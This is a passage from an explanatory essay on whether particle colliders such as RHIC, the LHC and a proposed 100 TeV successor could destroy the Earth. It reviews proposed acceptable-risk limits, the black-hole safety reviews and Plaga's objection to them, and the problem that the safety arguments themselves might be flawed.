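The calculation so far leaves out the benefits of the experiment, and a critic could say that this is bound to produce excessive caution. Kent thought this only partly fair, because people who refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for RHIC already know that it would produce valuable physics and have taken that into account. He conceded more about the figure of 10⁻¹⁵. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that, though perhaps small, could easily be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. Research can also have unforeseen harmful results, which makes the comparison very hard to carry out.

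Practical Ethics' *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, an Oxford blog post from 2008, shows how little benefit would be enough on paper. Suppose that switching on the LHC has a probability *p* of killing everyone and otherwise makes every life *X* times better. The gamble has a positive expected value if

(1 − *p*) × *X* > 1

For a risk of one in a billion, *X* has to be only about 1.000000001, which is like adding two and a half seconds to an 80-year life. Including future people does not change the answer, provided they benefit in the same proportion. The post mentions two spin-offs of particle physics, medical imaging and the World Wide Web (which began at CERN), that have probably improved most people's lives by more than the required amount.

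The web is a poor example because it came from the need to manage information at CERN and did not depend on any particular dangerous collision. The calculation also compares running the machine with never running it. One reader commented that physicists could wait a few decades, study the dangers and still gain almost all the benefits. On that view, only the benefits lost by waiting should be weighed against the risk. Another commenter objected that the same rule would allow a 50% chance of destroying everything of value if success would slightly more than double that value. People who reject that bet need another rule for very large losses.

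Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and legal scholar, attempted a full cost-benefit analysis of RHIC in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, goes through his numbers. Posner valued a life at $50,000 and doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for future generations, which put the cost of losing the Earth at $600 trillion. He assumed a risk of one in 10 million a year, which gives an average loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting future losses at 3% a year. He put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year and its total cost at $1.7 billion. Including the risk turned the project's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

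Every important number here is uncertain enough to reverse the result. Posner suspected that the benefits might be close to zero. If they were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would barely cover its costs even with no risk. If the risk were at Dar and colleagues' bound of one in 500 million a year, the expected loss would fall to $10 million and the project would be worthwhile. At the most favourable Brookhaven bound, the loss would fall to $10,000.

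The value placed on a life has the opposite effect. Posner usually valued a life at about $2 million, but he cut this sharply for risks below one in a million, arguing that people tend to ignore such small chances. Parson found none of the reasons for this cut persuasive. Conventional values would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger, or $20 billion to $50 billion, far more than any plausible benefit. On Posner's original numbers, the collider breaks even at a risk of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year, which is 480 expected deaths a year. Few people would accept that many deaths from a physics experiment, and the method permits it mainly because it puts such a low value on each life.

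Posner also made a more basic mistake. He got his one in 10 million by choosing a value between two upper bounds, then used it as an estimate. Kent could legitimately assume the worst because he was testing whether a bound was reassuring. In a cost-benefit analysis, the same assumption exaggerates the danger, because the risk is set at its highest value while the benefits are set at their likely value. A reporter for The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, asked Harvard's experimental particle physicists whether Posner's calculation was right, and they unanimously said it was not.

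The nuclear physicist Joseph Kapusta replied to Posner by contrasting the collider with a lottery. A lottery that sells 5 million tickets is guaranteed to have a winner, but a bound of one in 5 million a year for RHIC does not mean that the collider would destroy the Earth if it ran for long enough. Kapusta interpreted the bound as an upper limit on the probability that the laws of nature allow such a disaster and that RHIC would trigger it. This is a good reason not to add up the risk over millions of years, but it makes no difference to a single decision about whether to start, because a one-in-5-million chance of losing 6 billion people amounts to 1,200 expected deaths whether the uncertainty is about a random draw or about physics. Kapusta called the odds "tiny but not zero" and left open whether they were acceptable.

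### Would such a limit stop everything?

Some people who discussed the argument with Kent thought that limits as low as 10⁻¹⁵ would halt all progress. He replied that nobody had identified another activity that would have to stop, and that policy could change if somebody did. He thought more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC a great deal. He accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen.

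The vacuum decay figures partly support him, since they suggest that a very strict limit does not rule out every experiment. Hut and Rees's count of cosmic-ray collisions implies that the risk at RHIC is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over ten years, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ if only gold nuclei count. Both figures are below even the limit of 10⁻²² a year, if the reasoning behind them is sound. But few other hazards would have left such clear evidence in nature.

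A demand for zero risk, however, would rule out every act. Calogero observed that every act, even taking a breath, has at least an absurdly small probability of ending the world.

Another objection is that a good life involves more than staying alive. People accept risk for pleasures such as mountain climbing, so perhaps humanity should also accept small dangers for the sake of knowledge. Kent found this arguable but thought that policy needs a value almost everyone shares, and that saving lives comes closest. Nobody had proposed an alternative with similar support. The comparison with mountaineering is also weak, because climbers choose the risk and mostly endanger only themselves.

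### The asteroid test

The asteroid test takes its standard from a natural risk, which avoids putting a price on lives. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a risk of 10⁻⁸ a year. Such an impact would cause mass extinctions, but some people might survive, so the risk of human extinction is perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. The test permits any man-made risk of extinction below that, and a stricter version requires the risk to be far below it. A Brookhaven memo of February 2000 discussed the test as a possible justification for the RHIC bounds.

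Kent reported that many thoughtful people found the test reasonable and that many others, himself included, did not. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that this hardly affects the total number of deaths, even though everyone alive today will almost certainly die within 120 years. The test also assumes that nobody can deflect an asteroid, though a small push some years in advance could do it. If a space agency learned to do this reliably, the natural risk would fall, and an experiment that had passed the test might then fail it without having become any more dangerous.

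It is also unclear whether society has ever accepted the natural risk. According to Parson, Posner put spending on the asteroid threat at about $4 million a year and argued that this was too little. People may have tolerated the danger mainly because they never thought about it.

The test also gives different answers depending on which disaster it uses. In *Existential Risks* (2014), Rees describes a more lenient view, on which people could accept a one-in-10-million risk of global disaster because the yearly chance of a devastating asteroid impact is higher. This is 100 times the risk allowed by the version based on extinction. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* limits the combined rate of all natural events that would destroy the planet to at most one in a billion years. Using that bound in the test could allow a man-made risk of 10⁻⁹ a year that is much larger than the natural one,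 because the true natural rate may be far lower than the bound.

Calogero also used asteroids for comparison, but thought a man-made risk should be between ten and 10,000 times smaller than the natural one. Starting from a natural risk of 10⁻⁸ a year and taking the largest factor, he would probably advise going ahead with a worthwhile project if he had a reliable guarantee that its risk was below one in a trillion a year. He did not derive the factor, and he expected many people to want a lower limit.

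He meant this figure only for large projects, because small risks add up when many people take them. If each of 6 billion people did something that carried a risk of one in a trillion a year, the total would be 0.6% a year, and humanity would have only about a one in six chance of lasting 300 years. Any limit applied to one experiment at a time has the same problem. A hundred experiments that each just pass the asteroid test would together be 100 times as dangerous as asteroids.

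Rees came to a similar range by a different route. Designers of nuclear power stations have to show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million a year. By the same standards, Rees argued, the public might properly demand a risk below one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, before allowing an experiment that threatened the whole Earth. These limits are looser than scaling by the number of deaths would give. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, an event that killed 7 billion would need a probability of about one in 7 trillion a year to have the same expected toll.

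Rees said he would feel uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that he had less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong about what happens when atoms collide at unprecedented energies. But he also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on "the hidden cost of saying no", because a forbidden experiment might have revealed something like a new source of energy. He thought such a discovery very unlikely too, so the decision involves comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

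### People who never agreed to the risk

Critics also objected to who had judged the risk. Brookhaven's director chose the four reviewers, and Posner complained that they had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta defended the reviewers, saying that as far as he knew, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had not written a paper together before the review. He added that physicists enjoy finding faults in each other's work.

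This shows that the reviewers were largely independent of each other, but Posner objected to their ties to their own field. One of them, Sandweiss, had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven. The other review came from physicists with ties to CERN, which was planning similar collisions. These ties don't make their physics wrong, but expertise in nuclear collisions doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much danger the rest of the world should accept. The early claim that a bound of one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin suggests that the reviewers had not thought hard about that question.

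Calogero noticed that some particle physicists dismissed the danger with jokes in private and wanted outsiders to leave the matter to them, yet insisted that biologists who altered genes needed oversight. He proposed that a "red team" should do its best to prove an experiment dangerous while a "blue team" made an objective assessment. He also thought that a laboratory should spend at least a few per cent of an experiment's budget on studying its risks, and do so before it had invested too much to turn back. Kent wanted the acceptable risk figure settled in advance, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the result, because a limit chosen after the bounds on the risk are known can too easily be one that those bounds already meet.

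Even if the panel were perfectly disinterested, the people at risk would still not have consented. American taxpayers paid for RHIC, and their elected representatives could have stopped it. Calogero asked whether it was fair that the rest of the world had no say, even though it faced the same danger.

Compensation cannot make up for the missing consent. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that the law allows people to carry on ordinary dangerous activities at their own peril because courts can make them pay for any damage. Nobody could pay for the loss of the Earth, so an experiment that threatens it is "at everyone's peril". Johnson also points out that American regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, whereas the Department of Energy judged the safety of its own collider.

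A literal requirement for everyone's consent would give each person on Earth a veto, and children and future generations could not consent at all. Governments already impose small risks on foreigners without asking them, such as by letting aircraft fly over other countries or power stations pollute the air. But many of the people exposed to those risks also benefit, and countries can negotiate rules with each other. The consent objection is therefore a reason to set the limit lower than the people running an experiment would choose for themselves, and to let representatives of those at risk help set it, but it does not provide a specific figure.

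The proposed limits range from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻²² a year, and hardly any of the difference comes from physics. The table lists each limit with the premise it depends on.

| Source | Highest acceptable risk | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient asteroid comparison, described by Rees | 10⁻⁷ a year | A man-made risk may be as high as the natural risk of global devastation |
| Posner's cost-benefit analysis | About 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year for RHIC, implied by his numbers | The benefits must exceed the average loss, with a life valued at $50,000 |
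| Glashow and Wilson | None stated | The published bounds are reassuring enough |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ a year | A man-made risk may be as high as the natural risk of extinction |
| Rees | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² for an experiment | Standards for nuclear power stations, tightened because the whole Earth is at stake |
| Kent, one expected death | Well below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole experiment | A gamble is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives |
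| Calogero | 10⁻¹² a year | A man-made risk should be 10,000 times smaller than the risk of a large asteroid impact |
| Kent, radiation standard | Well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year | The permitted risk should fall at least in proportion to the number of people who would die |
| Kent, with future generations | Well below 10⁻²² a year | The loss of 10¹⁷ future lives counts as much as the deaths of people now alive |

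## The black hole reviews before the Large Hadron Collider started

The RHIC reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, dismissed black holes quickly because gravity between particles is so weak, but they thought physicists should reconsider the question whenever a new machine reached higher energies. Their argument no longer worked for the LHC because some new theories allowed gravity to be much stronger at short distances.

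These theories add extra dimensions to the usual three of space. Matter and light stay in the usual three, while gravity spreads through all the dimensions, which would explain why it seems so weak. Two particles closer together than the width of an extra dimension would attract each other far more strongly than Newton's law predicts. The Planck energy, at which gravity becomes strong, is about 10¹⁶ TeV in ordinary gravity but could be as low as 1 TeV with extra dimensions. CERN planned to collide protons at 14 TeV.

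Ord and colleagues found no early theory paper that treated such black holes as a hazard, mainly because every paper assumed that they would evaporate at once. But in 2001 the physicists Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg suggested using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate. Critics then asked how anyone could rely on evaporation for safety when the experiment was supposed to test it.

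### The weak point of the first review

Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote CERN's first safety report on the LHC, the 14-page *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (2003). CERN's web page *The safety of the LHC* called them independent scientists, and five of the six worked outside CERN. According to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they considered black holes harmless because the black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation.

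Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that quantum effects near the edge of a black hole make it emit particles and lose mass. Smaller black holes radiate more intensely, so one made at the LHC should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Most physicists accept this, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the radiation directly. The physicist William Unruh called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" in the summary of a 2007 talk, though he thought the effect "almost certainly right". Johnson (2009) argues in *The Black Hole Case* that Unruh's doubts weakened the 2003 report.

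Another argument for evaporation does not depend on Hawking's derivation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless conservation of some quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has only the conserved quantities the quarks had, so it should be able to decay back into ordinary particles.

In 2007, after questions from the press and the public, CERN set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Four of the five members worked in CERN's theory division, and CERN did not present the group as independent. One member, Michelangelo Mangano, worked with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose earlier paper on the LHC as a "black hole factory" had prompted many of the questions. They spent nine months working out what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. The group relied on their paper, *Astrophysical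 implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), for its conclusions about stable black holes.

### If black holes did not evaporate

The group's own report, by Ellis and colleagues, starts from the cosmic-ray argument. They expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match one of these collisions. More than 3 × 10²² such rays have struck the Earth in 4.5 billion years, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has received the equivalent of about a billion programmes.

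These counts are not enough on their own, because the objection to the lunar argument about strangelets applies here too. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would cross the Earth at nearly the speed of light, in less than a twentieth of a second, while one made at the LHC could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Giddings and Mangano calculated that most black holes made at the LHC would still exceed the 11 kilometres per second needed to escape, but assumed that some would be trapped.

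An electric charge would remove the difference, because matter slows charged particles. Most of the black holes would start out charged, since they would form from quarks. The Earth would stop a black hole with a single unit of charge and a mass below about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. If the LHC could make stable charged black holes, billions of them would already have collected inside the Earth and the Sun.

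A dangerous black hole would have to be both stable and neutral, and no consistent theory is known to allow this. Black holes lose their charge through a quantum process, the Schwinger mechanism, that relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. Whatever kept a black hole stable by preventing Hawking radiation would probably also keep it charged. Giddings and Mangano could not strictly rule out a stable, neutral black hole, so they assumed one could exist. A fast neutral black hole would hit something about once on its way through the Earth and then carry on into space, so the Earth's survival is not evidence against such black holes.

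### How long the Earth would last

A trapped black hole would start out far smaller than a proton and grow by pulling nuclei away from the atoms around it. Once its gravity dominated a region wider than an atom, the surrounding material would flow in continuously. The speed of growth depends mainly on the crossover distance, below which gravity is stronger than its ordinary, weak form. If this distance is smaller than an atom, the stronger gravity stops speeding up the black hole's growth while the black hole is still microscopic.

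The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller they have to be. If they are all the same size and the Planck energy is 1 TeV, two extra dimensions would each be about half a millimetre across, three about 4 nanometres and four about 0.01 nanometres, a tenth of an atom's width. With four, the black hole would need around 300 billion years before it could attract matter from one atom's width away. With three, it would take 6.4 billion years to consume the Earth if the Planck energy is 1 TeV, or 20 billion if it is 2 TeV, both longer than the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left.

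With two extra dimensions, the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years. A single extra dimension would be so large that people would already have noticed it, unless space is strongly curved ("warped") along it. In the worst warped case, the Earth might last about 300,000 years.

These times are deliberately low estimates, because Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest conceivable growth. For example, they treated the solid parts of the Earth as a fluid that could fall freely into the black hole. They still conceded that the times for one and two extra dimensions were "too short to provide comfortable constraints". For those cases they looked for evidence in dense stars, where they instead assumed the slowest growth.

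| Extra dimensions | Shortest time for a black hole to consume the Earth | Longest time a dense star should survive |
|---|---|---|
| One, strongly warped | About 300,000 years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| Two | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| Three | 6 billion to 90 billion years, depending on the Planck energy | About 80 million years (white dwarf) |
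| Four to seven | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

### What old stars show

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A black hole crossing a white dwarf would meet over a million times as much matter as one crossing the Earth. According to Giddings and Mangano, that much matter would stop even an electrically neutral black hole if there are three or fewer extra dimensions.

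Only some white dwarfs are useful as evidence, because a strong magnetic field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed eight with weak enough fields. One of them, WD1236-495, is 10% heavier than the Sun and at least a billion years old.

The number of black holes a white dwarf would have collected depends on what cosmic rays are made of. An iron nucleus's energy is divided among 56 protons and neutrons, so each one collides with less energy than a single proton carrying the same total. Even if all cosmic rays were iron, contrary to most of the evidence, the star would trap more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

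For the same crossover distance, a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. A black hole that could destroy the Earth within 5 billion years would therefore destroy a white dwarf in about 260,000 years, and astronomers see white dwarfs thousands of times older than that. The survival of these white dwarfs is better evidence than the survival of the Earth, because nobody would be here to make observations if the Earth had been destroyed.

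The two parts of the argument also overlap. The Earth would outlast the Sun anyway if the crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres, and white dwarfs rule out stable black holes if it is above about 1.5 nanometres. Either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten without leaving a gap.

White dwarfs could not stop the heaviest black holes if there are four or more extra dimensions. Neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, but their magnetic fields are hundreds of times too strong for the cosmic rays to get through. Giddings and Mangano therefore used neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays would strike the companion, and some of the neutral black holes made there would fly into the neutron star, unaffected by its field. This argument is less certain, because it fails if nearly all the rays are heavy nuclei and cosmic neutrinos don't make black holes. But it also matters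 less, because with that many extra dimensions a black hole would take about 100 billion years to destroy the Earth.

Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008), in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. They sorted black holes by how strongly they radiate and looked for a reason each kind would be harmless. They found that an ordinary evaporating black hole of 10 TeV would lose mass at least 10^30 times faster than it gained it. They took several of their arguments from Giddings and Mangano, so their paper is only partly an independent check.

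### Plaga's objection

The most detailed published challenge appeared in August 2008, a month before the LHC's first beams. Rainer Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, found no technical mistake in Giddings and Mangano's calculations but argued that they had left out black holes that radiate weakly at first and more strongly as they grow. They had considered only black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never radiate. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published a model of the kind Plaga described in 2002.

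In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. By then its radiation pushes back so hard on the surrounding matter that the black hole takes in only as much as it gives off, a balance known as the Eddington limit. It stays the same size and emits about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun and equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second.

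The same black hole would barely affect a white dwarf. It would add about one ten-thousandth of the light the star already gives off as it cools, and would take more than ten billion times the star's present age to consume it. A white dwarf could therefore contain one without astronomers noticing. Thousands might give off enough light to notice, and Giddings and Mangano expected cosmic rays to make that many. Plaga suggested that they would tend to merge, which might keep the number in each star small, but left the question for further study. The argument from dense stars works only if anything that would destroy the Earth would also destroy them, which is false in this example.

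Plaga also objected that Giddings and Mangano had excluded black holes lighter than three times the Planck energy because existing theory cannot reliably describe them. The LHC might still make these black holes, and they might interact so weakly that they would pass straight through a white dwarf. With two extra dimensions, an interaction ten times weaker than expected would be enough to invalidate the white dwarf argument.

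Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied the same month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, arguing that Plaga had used a relation between size and mass that holds only in ordinary gravity. By the standard formula, a black hole as wide as the one in Plaga's example emits about 0.1 microwatts. His figure was 10²³ times higher, even though the radiation was supposed to be weaker than normal.

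Plaga replied in a revised version that the standard formula was irrelevant because the paper used Casadio and Harms's formula instead. The reply is partly fair, because a black hole radiates less as it grows in the standard theory but more in the alternative, so it can be unusually dim when tiny and unusually bright at a kilogram. At that mass, however, the black hole is as wide as the scale of the extra dimension, and Plaga acknowledged that nobody knew how to describe black holes in that range. The enormous power output therefore comes from extending the formula to a size where it may not apply.

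Casadio and Harms then examined the danger themselves, and in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (Casadio, Fabi and Harms, 2009) they calculated that a black hole in their model would evaporate before it could do harm. The result depends on the critical mass, at which a black hole starts to behave as it would in ordinary gravity. They put this mass at 100 kilograms or less, based on an extra dimension with a scale of 1 micrometre.

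Plaga pointed out that experiments at the time allowed a scale of up to 44 micrometres. Since the critical mass rises with the square of the scale, it could be about 100,000 kilograms. Plaga calculated that any critical mass above 13,000 kilograms would allow catastrophic growth. Plaga seems to be right about this. Casadio and colleagues had introduced 1 micrometre as an example and then treated the result as a limit. They had also mentioned another possible definition of the critical mass, and under it Plaga found that growth would be catastrophic for any reasonable scale.

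Plaga therefore showed that the published arguments did not cover every case, but did not show that the remaining case was at all likely. For that case to occur, the critical mass would have to be far higher than Casadio and colleagues thought reasonable, and an unproven theory of black hole radiation would have to be correct, even at sizes where nobody understands the physics. Plaga spoke of a "residual risk" and, like CERN, gave no probability. Giddings and Mangano's comment did not address the objection about lighter black holes.

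Another critic, the German biochemist Otto Rössler, received even less of an answer. According to *The Black Hole Case*, two major journals rejected his work and CERN's scientists never formally responded to it. CERN did post comments on it, but on a website about its environmental record rather than on its science or safety pages.

### "No conceivable danger"

The president of the CERN Council, which governs the laboratory, asked for an independent opinion on the 2008 documents. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The full committee, which advises CERN but whose members come from outside it, endorsed the panel's review. 't Hooft had given Plaga critical comments on an earlier draft, so at least one reviewer knew the opposing case well.

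None of these documents contains an acceptable risk figure. Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". As Ord and colleagues point out, Giddings and Mangano never tried to give a probability of disaster.

There were good reasons not to publish a probability bound. The RHIC reviewers had published bounds, and people then treated them as estimates. A bound based on the count of natural collisions would have been just as easy to misread. If the Sun has survived the equivalent of a billion LHC programmes, the chance of disaster per programme is at most about 3 in a billion, with 95% confidence. Taken at face value, this allows 20 expected deaths, which fails Kent's test of one expected death. But the bound leaves out black hole evaporation and all the evidence from other stars, and it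 treats a fixed fact of nature as if it were decided by chance in each programme.

Because the reports avoid numbers, readers cannot tell how sure the reviewers were, or whether they had become more sure by 2008. The 2003 report concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat", and the 2008 report repeated the phrase. Between the two reports, physicists had questioned the main argument about black holes, and Giddings and Mangano had spent nine months on a second argument for safety. It is hard to see why that extra work was needed if the phrase was already justified in 2003.

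*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* makes the harsher criticism that physicists replaced their safety arguments as theory undermined them. This is only partly true of the LHC, because the 2008 report still relied on black holes evaporating and added the evidence from stars in case they did not. But anyone who read only the conclusions would not have known that the safety argument had changed.

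The lack of an acceptable figure also makes it impossible to know what result would have stopped the collider. Giddings and Mangano's phrase "no risk of any significance" implies that some level of risk would be significant, but they did not say what level. The reviewers could have stated how confident they were in each layer of the argument, and which findings would have made them recommend a delay, without giving a single overall probability.

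### The LHC since 2008 and its possible successor

Plaga had proposed raising the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time and checking for anything dangerous before going further. CERN came close to doing this, but because of technical problems rather than Plaga's proposal. The LHC's first high-energy run, in 2010, was at 7 TeV, about 3.5 times the previous record. The energy rose to 8 TeV in 2012, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022.

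Experiments at the LHC have found no sign of large extra dimensions or microscopic black holes, according to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024). This strengthens the first layer of the safety case, that the LHC probably cannot make black holes. It is weaker evidence against stable black holes, because they would not evaporate and so would not give off the burst of particles that is a black hole's most distinctive signal.

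The Large Hadron Collider has run without a catastrophe, which also counts against Plaga's example. Theorists had predicted that it could produce up to one black hole a second. Plaga suggested that a slow one might grow close to the collider and look like a major nuclear explosion there. People elsewhere could have survived and reported such an event.

The 2008 review assumed a collision energy of 14 TeV, which the upgraded LHC is not due to exceed. The upgraded collider should make more collisions than the review assumed, perhaps two or three times as many, but this makes little difference because cosmic rays hitting the Sun have already produced the equivalent of a billion LHC programmes.

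The Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor that could collide protons at 100 TeV, would be a bigger change. A cosmic ray needs about 50 times more energy to match one of its collisions than to match one at the LHC. Rays that energetic are thousands of times rarer, so far fewer comparable collisions have occurred naturally.

Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the safety analysis for a 100 TeV collider. They calculated how many stable black holes the Earth would trap and how fast they would grow, and they ruled out charged ones. They also considered natural sources of black holes that earlier studies had missed. According to the 2024 paper, they found that with three or more extra dimensions of space, a black hole would take longer than the lifetime of the Solar System to reach a macroscopic size. With one or two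 extra dimensions, the case for safety again depends on white dwarfs and neutron stars.

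## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

The LHC safety reviews gave no probability of disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on them, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. Such a figure is hard to take literally, because even careful physicists make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. In October 2008, a month after the LHC's first beams, Ord and colleagues at the same institute released a paper on argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind a probability figure is wrong.

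### Adding the risk of a mistake

A safety report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion is assuming that its own argument is sound. To get the total risk, you also have to count the cases in which the argument is flawed:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

In the example that Ord and colleagues give, the argument looks very solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. The sound case contributes 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. For a world of 8 billion people, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

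Refining the original calculation would barely change the total risk. If the same argument gave 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹, the total would still be one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The total therefore depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument failed, which nobody has measured. The table varies this probability and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

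| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |

Argument error matters much less for ordinary risks. An extra 0.001 percentage points makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but if that figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion and could be higher by far more.

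Some people objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists have described ways they might do harm. The reply leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be to count.

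They also applied the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance raises the one-in-a-billion figure to about one in 10 million.

### Theories, models and calculations

A safety argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The theory is the general science behind the argument, such as Newton's laws of motion. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by treating an asteroid and the Earth as the only two bodies that matter. The calculations produce a number from the model. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, not exactly true.

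Lord Kelvin calculated how long the Earth would have taken to cool and estimated its age at between 20 million and 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. The error was in his theory, which left out the heat that radioactivity generates inside the Earth because nobody yet knew about it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a simpler mistake, when one piece of software supplied numbers in imperial units to another that expected metric ones. Biologists went more than 30 years without noticing that humans have 46 chromosomes, not the 48 they had counted.

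A safety argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations are all sound. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, the chance that all three are right is about 98.8%, which leaves about a 1.2% chance of a flaw.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper that used supernovae to bound the strangelet risk at RHIC. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. They thought this would easily overshadow the published bound, which was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years of RHIC. But it would add more risk than that only if the chance of disaster given a mistake were above about one in 150,000, since 0.3% of one in 150,000 is 2 × 10⁻⁸.

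### How often published work is wrong

Ord and colleagues took most of their evidence on error rates from medicine. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, mostly for honest mistakes. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that an error could kill a patient. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

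Newer studies use AI to look for mistakes in far more papers. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated check on more than 37,000 mathematics papers and reported error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. (The abstract gives 6.1% as the lowest rate but lists 3.6% for another field, so it seems to contain an error.) Such checkers also raise false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human experts reviewed 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them.

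These rates are hard to transfer to a collider review. Most errors in a paper do not overturn its conclusion, and critics examined the collider reviews far more closely than most papers. But the reviews did have gaps that needed fixing. The first RHIC report treated a one in 10,000 risk as comfortable, and the first LHC report relied on black holes evaporating. If any such gap counts as a flaw, the chance that a review contains one is far higher than one in 1,000.

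But none of those repairs uncovered a real danger, which suggests that the risk given a flaw of that kind is low. Someone who counts only flaws serious enough to hide a disaster will estimate a much lower chance of a flaw and a much higher risk given one. Either definition is fine, as long as it is the same for both estimates.

Ord and colleagues may have mixed the two in assessing the LHC. For the sake of argument, they assumed that the chance of an error in its safety case was as low as one in 10,000. To stay within their illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of catastrophe if the safety case was wrong would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

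The safety case itself provides much of the missing argument because it has several layers, and a flaw in one would usually leave the others intact. For example, a mistake about white dwarfs would not affect whether black holes evaporate. A disaster would require all the layers to fail together, which should be much less likely than a single error. The 0.15% figure therefore seems less bold than Ord and colleagues suggest, though it still isn't a measurement.

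### Castle Bravo

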